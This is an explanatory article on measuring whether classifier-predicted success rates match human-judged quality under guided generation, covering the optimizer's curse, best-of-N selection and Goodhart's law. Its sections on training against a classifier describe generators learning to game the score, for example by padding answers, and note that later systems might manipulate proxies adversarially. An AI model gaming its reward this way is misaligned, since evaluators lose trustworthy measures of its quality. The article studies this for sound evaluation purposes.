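# Measuring whether a classifier's predicted success rate matches the true quality of the outputs it guides

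## How classifiers steer generation, and the success rates to compare

An attribute classifier is a model that scores whether an output has a stated property, such as a sentence being positive in tone, a reply being free of insults, or a protein being likely to bind its target. Developers often use these scores to select outputs, or to steer or train a generative model towards high-scoring ones, which is known as guided generation. They then tend to use the same scores as evidence that the steering worked. This is sound only if the share of outputs that the classifier predicts to be successful matches the share that people, or a laboratory test, find successful.

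The two shares can differ widely. Suppose that a language model drafts short replies to customers, steered by a classifier of positive tone. Of the steered replies, 92% pass the classifier, but raters accept only about 72% (a later section explains how to estimate this from a small number of labels). This fictional example will return, with the same generator steered at five strengths. The 92% comes from the common practice of running a pretrained classifier over the outputs and counting the passes. In *Do NOT Classify and Count*, Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026) show for text and images that this practice gives biased results, which vary significantly from one classifier to another.

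### Score, probability and threshold

A typical classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z$, which can be any real number. The logistic function $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, so a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a raw score of 2 becomes about 0.88. Users read $s$ as the probability that the output has the property, but the formula doesn't guarantee that this is correct. The output passes if $s \ge t$, where $t$ is a chosen threshold. The threshold is usually 0.5, but a company that worries more about insults than about losing good replies may set it to 0.9 for "free of insults".

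Some steering procedures need only the classifier's decision, others need the order of its scores, and others need the probability it assigns or how that probability changes when the generated output changes.

### How a classifier guides a generator

The simplest procedure, rejection sampling, draws outputs and discards those that fail the classifier. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, point out that this can be highly inefficient. For example, if one output in 50 passes, it takes an average of 50 outputs to get one that can be used. Every output that is kept has passed, so the final set has a 100% pass rate regardless of its quality.

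Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of N candidates, which the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) classifies as "generate-then-rank". *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) observes that the score affects only the final selection, not how the candidates are generated. Lin and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* that if the generator rarely produces a good response, search alone cannot recover one.

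A classifier can also intervene while a text is still growing. Yang and Klein's method multiplies the generator's probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) by the classifier's estimate that the finished text will have the attribute:

$$P(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far, attribute}) \propto P(\text{attribute} \mid \text{text so far, token}) \times P(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

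For example, the generator might give "want" a probability of 0.6 and "prefer" 0.2, while the classifier predicts a 0.1 probability of a formal sentence after "want" and 0.6 after "prefer". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.06 for "want" and 0.12 for "prefer", so "prefer" becomes twice as likely as "want".

Gradient guidance suits generators that work on continuous quantities, above all diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or a molecule in many small steps. Each step computes the direction in which a small change would most raise the classifier's probability, then moves the unfinished output in that direction. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as adding $\lambda \nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t)$ to the generator's own direction, where $x_t$ is the unfinished image,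 $c$ the desired class and $\lambda$ a weight. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) lists uses of such guidance in images, drug molecules and proteins.

Finally, developers can train the generator with the score as its reward, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely and means no classifier has to run during generation. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) compares two versions. One trains only on samples that reach 0.5 on an automatic score, which 204,181 of 357,300 samples did (57.1%), and weights them equally. The other weights samples by their reward, and it performed better on every benchmark in the comparison.

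Guidance strength is the general name for the setting that controls how hard a procedure pushes towards high scores. Depending on the procedure, this is the threshold, the number of candidates, the weight $\lambda$, or the amount of training.

### The three rates and the gap

Checking a classifier's predicted success rate requires a ground truth, the judgement or measurement that the evaluator takes as correct, such as ratings from a panel or the result of a laboratory binding test. For $n$ outputs, let $s_i$ be the classifier's predicted probability that output $i$ is a success, and let $y_i$ be 1 if output $i$ is a success according to the ground truth and 0 otherwise.

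| Quantity | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | share of outputs that reach the classifier's threshold | $P = \frac{1}{n}\#\{i : s_i \ge t\}$ |
| Mean predicted probability | average of the classifier's probabilities | $M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ |
| True success rate | share of outputs that satisfy the criterion according to the ground truth | $T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$ |
| Calibration gap | predicted success rate minus true success rate, on the same outputs | $P - T$ or $M - T$ |

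In the customer-reply example, $P - T$ is 0.92 − 0.72, or 20 percentage points. A positive gap means the classifier overpredicts the success rate.

Both kinds of prediction occur in the literature. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), an early paper on changing the style of sentences, reports the pass rate, which it calls the "classifier score" and defines as the fraction of outputs that the classifier assigns to the target attribute. On its Amazon reviews dataset, this score did not correlate with human judgements of the systems. *Attribute Alignment* (2021) uses classifiers to predict the probability that a sentence has the attribute, and averaging these probabilities gives the mean predicted probability.

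A gap means little unless the evaluator states whether the prediction is the mean predicted probability, $M$, or the pass rate, $P$, because the two can differ even when the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose every output scores 0.7 and 70% of them succeed. The mean predicted probability is 70%, so $M - T$ is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, every output passes, so the pass rate is 100% and $P - T$ is 30 points. Raising the threshold to 0.8 changes neither the outputs nor their probabilities, but the pass rate drops to zero and $P - T$ becomes minus 70 points.

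The predicted and true success rates also need to be measured on the same outputs. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) studied a text generator guided by a short numerical code. They adjusted the code until the attached classifiers recognised the desired attributes, then generated text from it. According to an outside evaluator, the text matched those attributes only 41 to 47% of the time, where chance is about 42.5%. The classifiers had scored only the code, so their success did not directly measure whether the text had the attributes.

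Bing and Shao's outside evaluator was itself a set of classifiers. A held-out classifier is one that took no part in guiding the outputs it scores. *Mix and Match* (2022) also reports results from external classifiers, because a procedure that samples from the guiding classifier will naturally score high on it. A held-out classifier makes the comparison fairer, but its pass rate is still a prediction and can have its own calibration gap.

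### True and false positives

A classifier can err by failing a good output or by passing a bad one, and a single pass rate hides how often it does each. Consider 200 outputs that raters have labelled, half of them successes (the counts are again fictional):

| | Truly successful | Truly unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier passes | 90 | 20 |
| Classifier fails | 10 | 80 |

The true positive rate is the share of truly successful outputs that the classifier passes, here 90 of 100. The false positive rate is the share of truly unsuccessful outputs that it passes, here 20 of 100. Writing them as TPR and FPR, the pass rate of any set of outputs is

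$$P = \text{TPR} \times T + \text{FPR} \times (1 - T)$$

where both rates refer to that same set. For the table this gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55, five points above the true success rate. The formula also sets a ceiling. With these two rates, no set of outputs could pass more than 90% of the time, however good it was, so a pass rate of 92% would be a sign that the rates had changed. Guidance can change them, since it favours whatever scores highly, mistakes included; the next section takes up how.

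### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Evaluators call a classifier "good" in at least three senses. Its accuracy is the share of its decisions that are correct, which is 85% in the table (170 of 200). It is calibrated if a share $s$ of the outputs to which it gives probability $s$ actually succeed. It ranks well if it usually scores a successful output higher than an unsuccessful one.

A classifier that gives every output a score of 0.7, when 70% of outputs succeed, is perfectly calibrated but can't rank them. It is useless for best-of-N sampling because all candidates tie. Suppose instead that half the outputs succeed, and a classifier gives every success 0.99 and every failure 0.90. It ranks perfectly, so best-of-N sampling will find a success whenever the candidates include one. But its mean predicted probability is 94.5%, while the true success rate is 50%, and at a threshold of 0.5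 it passes every output. Raising the threshold to 0.95 makes all its decisions correct without correcting its probabilities.

Calibration also requires more than a zero gap between the average prediction and the true success rate. Suppose a classifier gives half the outputs 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and 70% of each half succeed. The average prediction equals the true rate only because two 20-point errors cancel. If a procedure then selects the outputs scored 0.9, the classifier will overestimate their success rate by 20 points.

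Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026), in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, found that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it ranks language models. They trained classifiers to detect strategies in replies to hate speech and scored them by macro-F1, a measure related to accuracy that gives each class equal weight. They then compared how the classifiers and two human experts ranked six language models. The classifier for replies that point out hypocrisy had a macro-F1 of only 0.64, but its ranking agreed closely with the experts' (a Kendall's τ of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). The classifier for empathy had a macro-F1 of 0.81, but its agreement with the experts was not statistically significant. The study ranked only six models, and ranking models is easier than picking the better of two replies, so the hypocrisy result supports using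 that classifier to compare models but is much weaker evidence for using it to choose outputs.

### Meeting the criterion and being a good output

So far "success" has meant that an output satisfies a stated criterion, but such an output can still be bad. Triaridis and colleagues study images with structural flaws, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers, and note that these flaws can occur even in images that match the intended condition. Steering towards the condition does not reliably remove them. In one of their artificial datasets, where an image should contain only one kind of shape, ordinary classifier guidance reduced the number of flawed images by 11%. In another, where no shape should appear twice, it increased the number by about 2%.

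A measured success rate can also understate quality. Yang and Klein asked their system to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that scans, rhymes and ends a sentence, and used a rule-based checker to test all three. The system succeeded 44% of the time and Shakespeare's own lines 45%, which Yang and Klein attribute to the checker being too narrow. A grammar model built for modern English gave Shakespeare the lowest score, so using it to measure quality would have added another doubtful predictor. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) is more careful with its own generators. It accepts that classifiers can check the attributes, but relies on human raters to judge how natural the sentences are.

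The best method can depend on what is measured. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) tested several ways of controlling the difficulty of a chatbot's replies with six learners of Japanese. The learners understood 83.3% of the replies with next-token reweighting, against 39.4% with a plain prompt. Using word lists to pick the easiest of five candidate replies reached only 58.3%, but the learners rated those conversations slightly more natural (7.50 out of 10, against 7.33 for reweighting). With 36 replies per method, the difference in naturalness could easily be chance, while the difference in comprehension is large. The study also tested an automatic measure that compares a classifier's estimate of a reply's difficulty with the target level. This measure correlated only 0.40 with what the learners reported, so a reply that the classifier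 rates as easy is not necessarily one that a beginner understands.

The evaluator therefore has to decide, before labeling begins, which of the two the true success rate will measure. In the customer reply example, the raters judge only whether the reply is positive in tone, so a cheerful reply that ignores the customer's complaint counts as a success. If they were asked instead whether they would send the reply, the true success rate would probably be lower than 72% and the gap wider. Part of that wider gap would come from using a tone classifier to predict something it was never trained to detect.

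## Why classifiers overpredict success on the outputs they select

A classifier's predicted success rate can exceed the true one for four reasons. Its false passes may outnumber its false rejections. Its scores contain errors, so selecting the highest-scoring outputs favors those whose scores are too high. Guidance can change which outputs receive a given score. Finally, the classifier may have learned to detect something other than what the raters judge. Several of these problems often occur together, but they need different remedies.

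### Errors that don't cancel

A classifier that makes mistakes can still report the right success rate, as long as its false passes and false rejections balance. The pass-rate formula, which Saaro and colleagues credit to George Forman's 2008 work on counting with classifiers, shows when they do. With $p$ for the true success rate, subtracting it from both sides gives the calibration gap:

$$P - p = \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p) - (1-\text{TPR}) \cdot p$$

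The first term is the share of all outputs that are bad but pass. The second is the share that are good but fail. They are equal at the break-even point

$$p^* = \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR} + 1 - \text{TPR}}$$

The classifier overpredicts when the true success rate is below $p^*$, because there are then enough bad outputs for false passes to outnumber false failures. It underpredicts when the rate is above $p^*$.

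Saaro and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1. If 30 of 100 outputs are good, it passes 27 of them along with 7 of the 70 bad ones, so it predicts a success rate of 34% when the true rate is 30%. The predicted and true rates match at 50%. When the true rate is 70%, the classifier predicts 66%, and when it is 90%, the classifier predicts 82%. It therefore overestimates generators with a true rate below 50% and underestimates those above it, and a 10-point improvement in the true rate raises the predicted rate by only 8 points.

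GPT-5 underpredicted success when used as a classifier on generated stories. Raters accepted 80 of 100 stories by the language model Llama-2-7B as having the requested sentiment, while GPT-5 passed 74.3% of a set of 10,000. On the labelled stories, GPT-5 rejected 10 of the 80 good ones and passed one bad one. Those error rates put the break-even point, where wrong rejections and wrong passes cancel out, at around 30%, far below the 80% that raters accepted.

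The evidence for overprediction is weaker when the true success rate is low. Raters accepted 5 of 100 pictures from the image generator Stable Cascade as showing the right number of animals, while two object detectors passed about 9% and 10% of the full set of 10,000. But the same detectors passed 4 and 5 of the 100 labelled pictures, so the excess may be due to chance in which pictures were labelled. A third model, LLaVA, passed none of the pictures, so it matched the raters' judgments on 95 of the 100 even though it missed all 5 successes.

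The error rates also depend on the generator. LLaVA passed 48 of the 61 correct pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 58 of the 65 from FLUX.1, but none of the 5 from Stable Cascade. An evaluator who inverts the formula to recover the true rate, as a later section does, must therefore measure the error rates on the generator being evaluated.

The mean predicted probability, like the pass rate, can be wrong when the share of good outputs changes. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, and 0.1 to the rest. On a set where half the outputs are good, it is perfectly calibrated. On a set where 30% are good, 34% of outputs score 0.9, but only 79% of those succeed. The mean predicted probability is about 37%, seven points too high, while the pass rate is four points too high. A classifier calibrated on a balanced test set will overpredict for any generator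 that succeeds less than half the time and makes the same kinds of mistakes.

Suppose a developer filters the 100 outputs from the first example and keeps the 34 that pass. Of these, 27 are good, so filtering has raised the true success rate from 30% to 79%. It has also raised the pass rate from 34% to 100%, so the gap between the two has grown from 4 points to 21. Every bad output that remains is a false pass, so the false positive rate is now 1 and the break-even point is 100%, which means the classifier can no longer underpredict.

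Other forms of guidance have the same tendency, though to a lesser extent. In the customer-reply example, 92 of every 100 steered replies pass and 72 are good. Even if all 72 good replies pass, at least 20 of the 28 bad ones must pass too, a false positive rate of at least 71%. Few developers would adopt a classifier with that rate on an ordinary sample, so steering has probably favoured the kind of bad reply that the classifier misses.

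### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

Selecting outputs by their classifier score causes overprediction even when the classifier's errors are random and average to zero. Suppose each output has a merit $G$, such as how positive a large panel of raters would find it, and the classifier's raw score is $S = G + E$, where $E$ is its error. Merit and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator produces 100 candidates, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest score.

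The highest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.51 on average. The score is the sum of two such variables, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Merit and error have the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any given score:

$$E[G \mid S] = \frac{S}{2}$$

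The winner's expected merit is therefore about 1.77, and the other 1.77 of its expected score is error. Over all 100 candidates, the average score and the average merit are both zero, so an evaluator who checked a random sample would find no gap between the two on average.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler assume that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors average to zero for an option of any given true value. A decision maker who always takes the option with the highest estimate should still expect it to be worth less than estimated.

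*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the short proof. It compares the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, with the option that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's does. This excess averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one. The proof doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors.

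The size of the disappointment depends on the candidates. With options of equal true value and independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, because selection then depends more on those differences and less on error. Smith and Winkler's original figures overstated this shrinkage because of a mistake in their simulation. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, instead of the 0.22 originally printed. At a spacing of three standard deviations, it is 0.07.

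Errors that the candidates share cause less overprediction. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and an option with such an estimate is selected. If the errors are identical, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the selected option's estimate is right on average. Similarly, if a classifier's mistake raises the score of every reply to a certain customer by the same amount, it does not affect which reply is selected. Selection leads to overprediction when mistakes raise one candidate's score above another's.

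#### Why rescaling removes the excess

In the example with 100 candidates, halving every score removes the overprediction, because the winner's expected score becomes 1.77, the same as its expected merit. The original scores were unbiased, meaning that outputs of merit 2 scored 2 on average. But outputs that scored 2 had an average merit of only 1, because high scores are partly due to positive errors. The halved scores are calibrated, meaning that outputs that score 1 have an average merit of 1. The optimizer's curse affects scores that are only unbiased, but does not affect calibrated scores.

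If merit has variance $s^2$ around a mean of zero and error has variance $e^2$, the correcting factor is $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. It is one half when the two variances are equal and approaches zero as $e^2$ becomes much larger than $s^2$. Smith and Winkler's remedy is the general form of this correction. The analyst chooses a prior distribution for the true values, updates it with the estimates by Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by their posterior means. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions come from. A consultant may have no good answer, but someone evaluating a classifier can label a sample of ordinary outputs and measure how often those in each score range succeed. However, few labelled outputs reach the extreme scores that a strong search finds, a problem discussed in a later section.

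Rescaling corrects the prediction, but the same candidate wins before and after the division by two. The best of the 100 candidates has an expected merit of 2.51, and the one with the highest noisy score still averages about 0.73 less. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the true quality of a best-of-N winner depends on the scores only through their ranks, so no rescaling that keeps their order can improve it.

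Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the winner's curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites, scores them on a small set of test questions, and keeps the best if it beats the current instruction. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Their theoretical model, which took its assumptions about merit from a separate pilot, predicted that rewrites kept in the first round of a 16-question run would overstate their gains by an average of 9.0 points, close to the observed 9.1. Its predictions were much less accurate for individual settings, including one where it predicted 7.0 points and the observed figure was 12.9.

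Hu and Tang's error came from having few test questions, so they could reduce it by adding more. The comparison with classifiers is limited because running a classifier again on the same output normally gives the same score, with the same error.

#### When high scores stop meaning much

The factor of one half assumes normally distributed errors, for which very large values are extremely rare. Gui and colleagues work out what happens under different error distributions when merit has an upper limit and the error is independent of merit. With normal errors, the winner's expected merit keeps rising towards that limit as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, which are very large more often, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, which are very large more often still, the highest scores come mostly from error, and the winner's expected merit eventually falls back to that of a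 random candidate.

Normally distributed errors can also do harm if they are larger for bad outputs than for good ones. The top scores then go mainly to bad outputs, and best-of-N can do worse than choosing at random. In one such simulation by Gui and colleagues, success declined even though the scorer's rank accuracy was 0.83.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws a related distinction between cases where further optimizing a measure is useless and cases where it is harmful, and proves that the tail of the error distribution determines which occurs. The harmful case seems to be uncommon in practice. When Gui and colleagues examined public collections of 32 responses per prompt across five tasks, true success declined with more candidates only in code generation. The gap between predicted and true success can therefore grow while true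 success is still rising.

### When the same score stands for different outputs

For one kind of selection, calibrating the classifier once is enough to avoid the optimizer's curse.

Suppose that a classifier is calibrated on a generator's ordinary outputs. Draw $N$ outputs independently and choose one by any rule that uses only the $N$ scores. Say the scores are $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and the rule picks output $i$. Since the draws are independent, the other scores give no information about whether output $i$ succeeds. Since the rule uses only the scores, its choice gives no information beyond them either. Therefore

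$$P(y_i = 1 \mid s_1, \dots, s_N,\ \text{choice} = i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid s_i) = s_i$$

On average, a share $s$ of the chosen outputs that score $s$ succeed. The classifier is therefore still calibrated after selection, so $M - T$ differs from zero only by chance.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 ordinary outputs scoring 0.9 succeed. A selection rule that uses only the score cannot distinguish the 900 successes from the 100 failures, so about 90% of the outputs it selects from this group will succeed. This holds for a threshold and for best-of-N with any N. The same argument does not apply to the pass rate.

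The proof assumes that the draws are independent and come from one fixed population, that the selection rule uses only the scores, and that the generator does not change. Guidance in practice often violates at least one of these assumptions.

#### Selection within prompts

A classifier can be calibrated over all prompts together without being calibrated on each type of prompt. Suppose outputs scoring 0.9 succeed 100% of the time on simple questions about opening hours (type A) and 80% of the time on complaints about a late refund (type B). If these outputs come equally from both types, 90% of them succeed and the classifier is calibrated. If 10% come from A and 90% from B, the score is still 0.9, but the success rate is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 80%, or 82%.

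Best-of-N can cause this shift without any change in the prompts. Suppose half the prompts are type A and half are type B, and half the outputs on each type score 0.9. Outputs with that score always succeed on type A and succeed 80% of the time on type B. Another fifth of the outputs on type A score almost 1 and all succeed, while type B never produces such a score. All other outputs score close to zero and fail. The classifier is calibrated on ordinary outputs. Suppose we then select the highest-scoring of ten candidates for each prompt. On type A, the winner scores 0.9 only if none of the ten scores almost 1, which has a probability of about $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. On type B, almost every winner scores 0.9. About a tenth of the winners scoring 0.9 therefore come from type A, and 82% of all winners with that score succeed. Over all winners, the mean predicted probability is about 94%, but the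 true success rate is about 90%.

The independence step in the proof fails here because the other candidates' scores are evidence about the prompt's type. If nine other replies to the same prompt score no higher than 0.9, the prompt is probably of type B, and the chosen reply's chance of success is lower than its score. The classifier would instead underpredict if the winners scoring 0.9 came mostly from type A.

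#### Search that uses more than the score

A procedure may also choose between outputs using criteria other than their final scores. Suppose it breaks ties by taking the shorter reply, and short replies scoring 0.9 succeed only 80% of the time because they tend to skip the customer's question. The chosen replies will then succeed less often than their scores predict, even if the classifier was perfectly calibrated before selection.

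Next-token reweighting has a subtler effect. It can give two replies with the same final score very different chances of appearing, depending on how highly the classifier scored their opening words. Gradient guidance can go further and push the classifier's input outside anything in its training data, which a later section examines.

#### Training that changes the generator

After training, the generator may produce outputs that the classifier scores at 0.9 for reasons that used to be rare. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model (a model that scores outputs for use in training or selection) may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Choosing high-scoring answers then yields longer answers that are no better.

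As a hypothetical example, suppose that before training, 80% of the outputs scoring 0.9 are long because they are informative, and 95% of these succeed. The other 20% are long because they are padded, and 70% of these succeed. The overall success rate is 90%, which matches the score. If padding is easier to learn than informativeness, training may reverse the proportions, and the success rate at a score of 0.9 would fall to 75%. The classifier has not changed, but its calibration data describe the generator as it was before training.

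### A different criterion or different material

A classifier can perform the task it was trained for perfectly and still overpredict success, because raters may be judging something else. Suppose a tone classifier detects cheerful wording without error, while raters judge whether the tone suits the customer's message. Of 100 ordinary replies, 80 are cheerful, and 60 of those suit the message. Of the 20 that aren't cheerful, 5 suit it. The classifier passes 80% of the replies, but the true success rate is 65%, a gap of 15 points.

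If steering makes every reply cheerful and three quarters of cheerful replies still suit the message, the pass rate rises to 100% and the true success rate rises to 75%, leaving a gap of 25 points. More training on the same labels would not narrow the gap, because the classifier already reproduces them perfectly. Steering can raise the true success rate above 75% only if it also changes which cheerful replies the generator writes.

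A version of this problem arises in protein design, where laboratory experiments supply the training labels. *Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes a trade-off among these experiments. Some measure the desired property directly but cover at most a few thousand proteins, while others cover hundreds of thousands or even millions but give only a biased proxy. For example, researchers may put variants of an enzyme into cells that need it to survive, then count the variants to see which become more common. Factors unrelated to the enzyme's activity also affect those counts. A classifier trained on the counts learns to predict them, so a protein chosen for its high score may owe part of that score to these other factors.

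Even when the criterion is the same, the text can differ, because developers often take a classifier trained on human writing, such as forum comments, and run it on generated text. On a forum, "thank you so much" may be a reliable sign of a friendly comment. In a language model's replies to customers, the phrase may appear in nearly everything, including replies that go on to blame the customer. Saaro and colleagues note that the outputs being evaluated usually differ from the classifier's training data, which changes its error rates.

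This mismatch doesn't always inflate the prediction. One of the classifiers Saaro and colleagues tested was a small sentiment model built from existing multilingual sentiment datasets. It passed 61% of the stories by Llama-3.3-70B, while raters accepted 87 of the 100 they read. The study doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar material from the classifier's general weakness, but it does show that an off-the-shelf classifier can underpredict success.

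Gui and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliar input. They had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, then had reward models choose among the same answers under different input formats. When one reward model was given the question and the answer, the share of correct choices did not fall significantly as the number of candidates grew. When it was given only the answer, correctness peaked at 4 candidates and was about 6 points lower at 256. The unfamiliar format, rather than the missing question, seems to have caused most of this decline, because the decline almost disappeared (0.8 points, which could be chance) when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual two-part format. The answer-only result was the only clear failure among the 16 combinations of task, reward model and format in the original test, so an unfamiliar format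 doesn't always cause one.

Guidance tends to make the mismatch worse. Fannjiang and Listgarten point out that a search for proteins with properties beyond those already observed must move away from the training data, into regions where the model's predictions are least reliable. Customer-service replies don't have to differ as much from the training data, but a strong enough search for high scores may still produce ones that do.

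### How the causes relate to Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one where optimization makes the relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and distinguishes four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial). Here the goal is true success and the proxy is the classifier's score.

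Counting errors fall outside this definition, at least until someone selects outputs. They distort the pass rate of any set, even one that nobody has optimized, and can make it too low. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't explain a gap on unguided outputs.

Picking the highest of many noisy scores is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of it, also used above, is a proxy equal to the goal plus normal noise. They write that the effect cannot be avoided, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both claims fit the example with 100 candidates, where halving the scores removes the overprediction but not the loss of merit from choosing by a noisy score.

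In the extremal variant, selection moves outputs into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. In the first, the proxy is a simplification that was accurate enough in the ordinary range, which fits a classifier applied to unfamiliar material. In the second, the relationship differs between regions. The shift from prompts of type A to type B resembles the second, though it requires only a change in the mix of prompts, not extreme scores. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as optimization increases. A correction fitted to ordinary outputs can fix regressional errors but may fail without warning on extremal ones.

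The causal variant arises when someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something that affects it, without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes students' grades. Similarly, training a generator to pad its answers changes their length, which used to correlate with quality, without changing their quality. The causal and regressional variants can be hard to distinguish from data alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that the two will look much the same in its experiments.

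The adversarial variant requires a second agent that has its own goals and manipulates the proxy or exploits how others use it. Selecting among the outputs of a fixed generator involves no such agent. Training a generator on a classifier's scores comes closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had begun to breed them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models of 2022 as too weak for adversarial strategies, and adversarial effects in them as therefore unlikely, but says it is entirely plausible that later systems will be capable of such strategies.

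When a classifier has learned a different criterion from the intended one, its overprediction can fall under more than one variant of Goodhart's law. If the two criteria differ by something unrelated to the goal, as with the unrelated factors that affect enzyme counts, selection produces a regressional effect with extra noise. If the generator learns to satisfy the classifier's criterion directly, the effect is causal.

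Knowing which labels to collect matters more to an evaluator than naming the variant. For each cause, the table lists its sign in the data and a check that can reveal it.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| False passes and false rejections don't cancel | The pass rate is wrong even on unguided outputs, too high for poor generators and too low for good ones | Label a random sample of unguided outputs, calculate TPR and FPR, and compare the true success rate with the break-even point |
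| Selection on noisy scores | Little or no average gap on unguided outputs, but high-scoring ones succeed less often than predicted and low-scoring ones more often | Recalibrate the scores on labelled unguided outputs, then see whether $M - T$ disappears on the selected ones |
| The same score stands for different outputs | The classifier is calibrated on unguided outputs but not on guided ones | Compare success rates at equal scores before and after guidance, separately for each type of prompt |
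| Different criterion | Raters reject many high-scoring outputs for the same reason | Ask raters to judge the classifier's original criterion and the intended one on the same outputs |
| Different material | The classifier does well on its own test data and badly on unguided outputs from the generator | Label both kinds of material under the same instructions and compare the error rates |

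## Choosing which outputs to label, and how to label them

All of these checks need labelled outputs. Choosing the outputs poorly or asking raters a vague question can create a false calibration gap or hide a real one.

### The rating sheet

The evaluator first turns the criterion into a question about a single output. "Would the customer who sent this message find the reply friendly?" is clearer than "Is the tone positive?", which leaves raters to decide whether a polite but cool reply counts. A few borderline examples with answers make the question clearer still. Raters should see the whole output and its prompt, since a reply can open cheerfully and end by blaming the customer.

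A second question should cover general quality, for example whether the reply deals correctly with the customer's problem, whatever its tone. Suppose raters answer both questions for 100 steered replies (the counts are fictional):

| | Good quality | Poor quality |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 60 | 12 |
| Not positive | 18 | 10 |

The success rate for the tone attribute is 72%, the quality rate is 78%, and 60% of replies succeed at both. The joint rate has to be counted reply by reply, because the two separate rates are compatible with any joint rate from 50% to 72%. Multiplying the two rates gives 56%, which is right only if tone and quality are independent.

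Papers on controlled generation often judge text quality and the requested attribute separately, without combining the two judgments. In *Taming the Beast*, Madotto (2021) compared chatbot replies separately on how human they seemed and on whether they had the requested style or topic. *Attribute Alignment* used separate five-point scales for relevance and language quality. In *Mix and Match*, people judged only the fluency of the sentiment-controlled text, so the paper doesn't report how often they thought it had the right sentiment. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) note in *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* that rewriting tasks raise the same difficulty, because success depends on several things at once.

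The outputs must come from the generator as it will be used, with the same kinds of prompts, guidance strength and filters. In *Attribute Alignment*, people rated only the sentences that a classifier had picked as most relevant, while the automatic scores were averaged over all 30 sentences per prompt, so the difference between the two results is not a calibration gap.

Raters should not know an output's score, which system produced it or how strongly it was steered, and the rating sheet should mix outputs from all systems in random order. The experts in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) saw neither the model's identity nor the automatic judge's label. The raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) knew the project's general aims but had not seen the automatic scores.

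### Several ratings per output

Raters disagree, so each output should get several independent ratings, usually three. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to combine them. If 60% of all potential raters would accept a reply, its expected average rating is 0.6 however many people rate it. A majority vote of three raters would accept it 65% of the time, and a majority vote of a very large panel would accept it almost always. So if majority votes define the ground truth, the true success rate depends partly on panel size.

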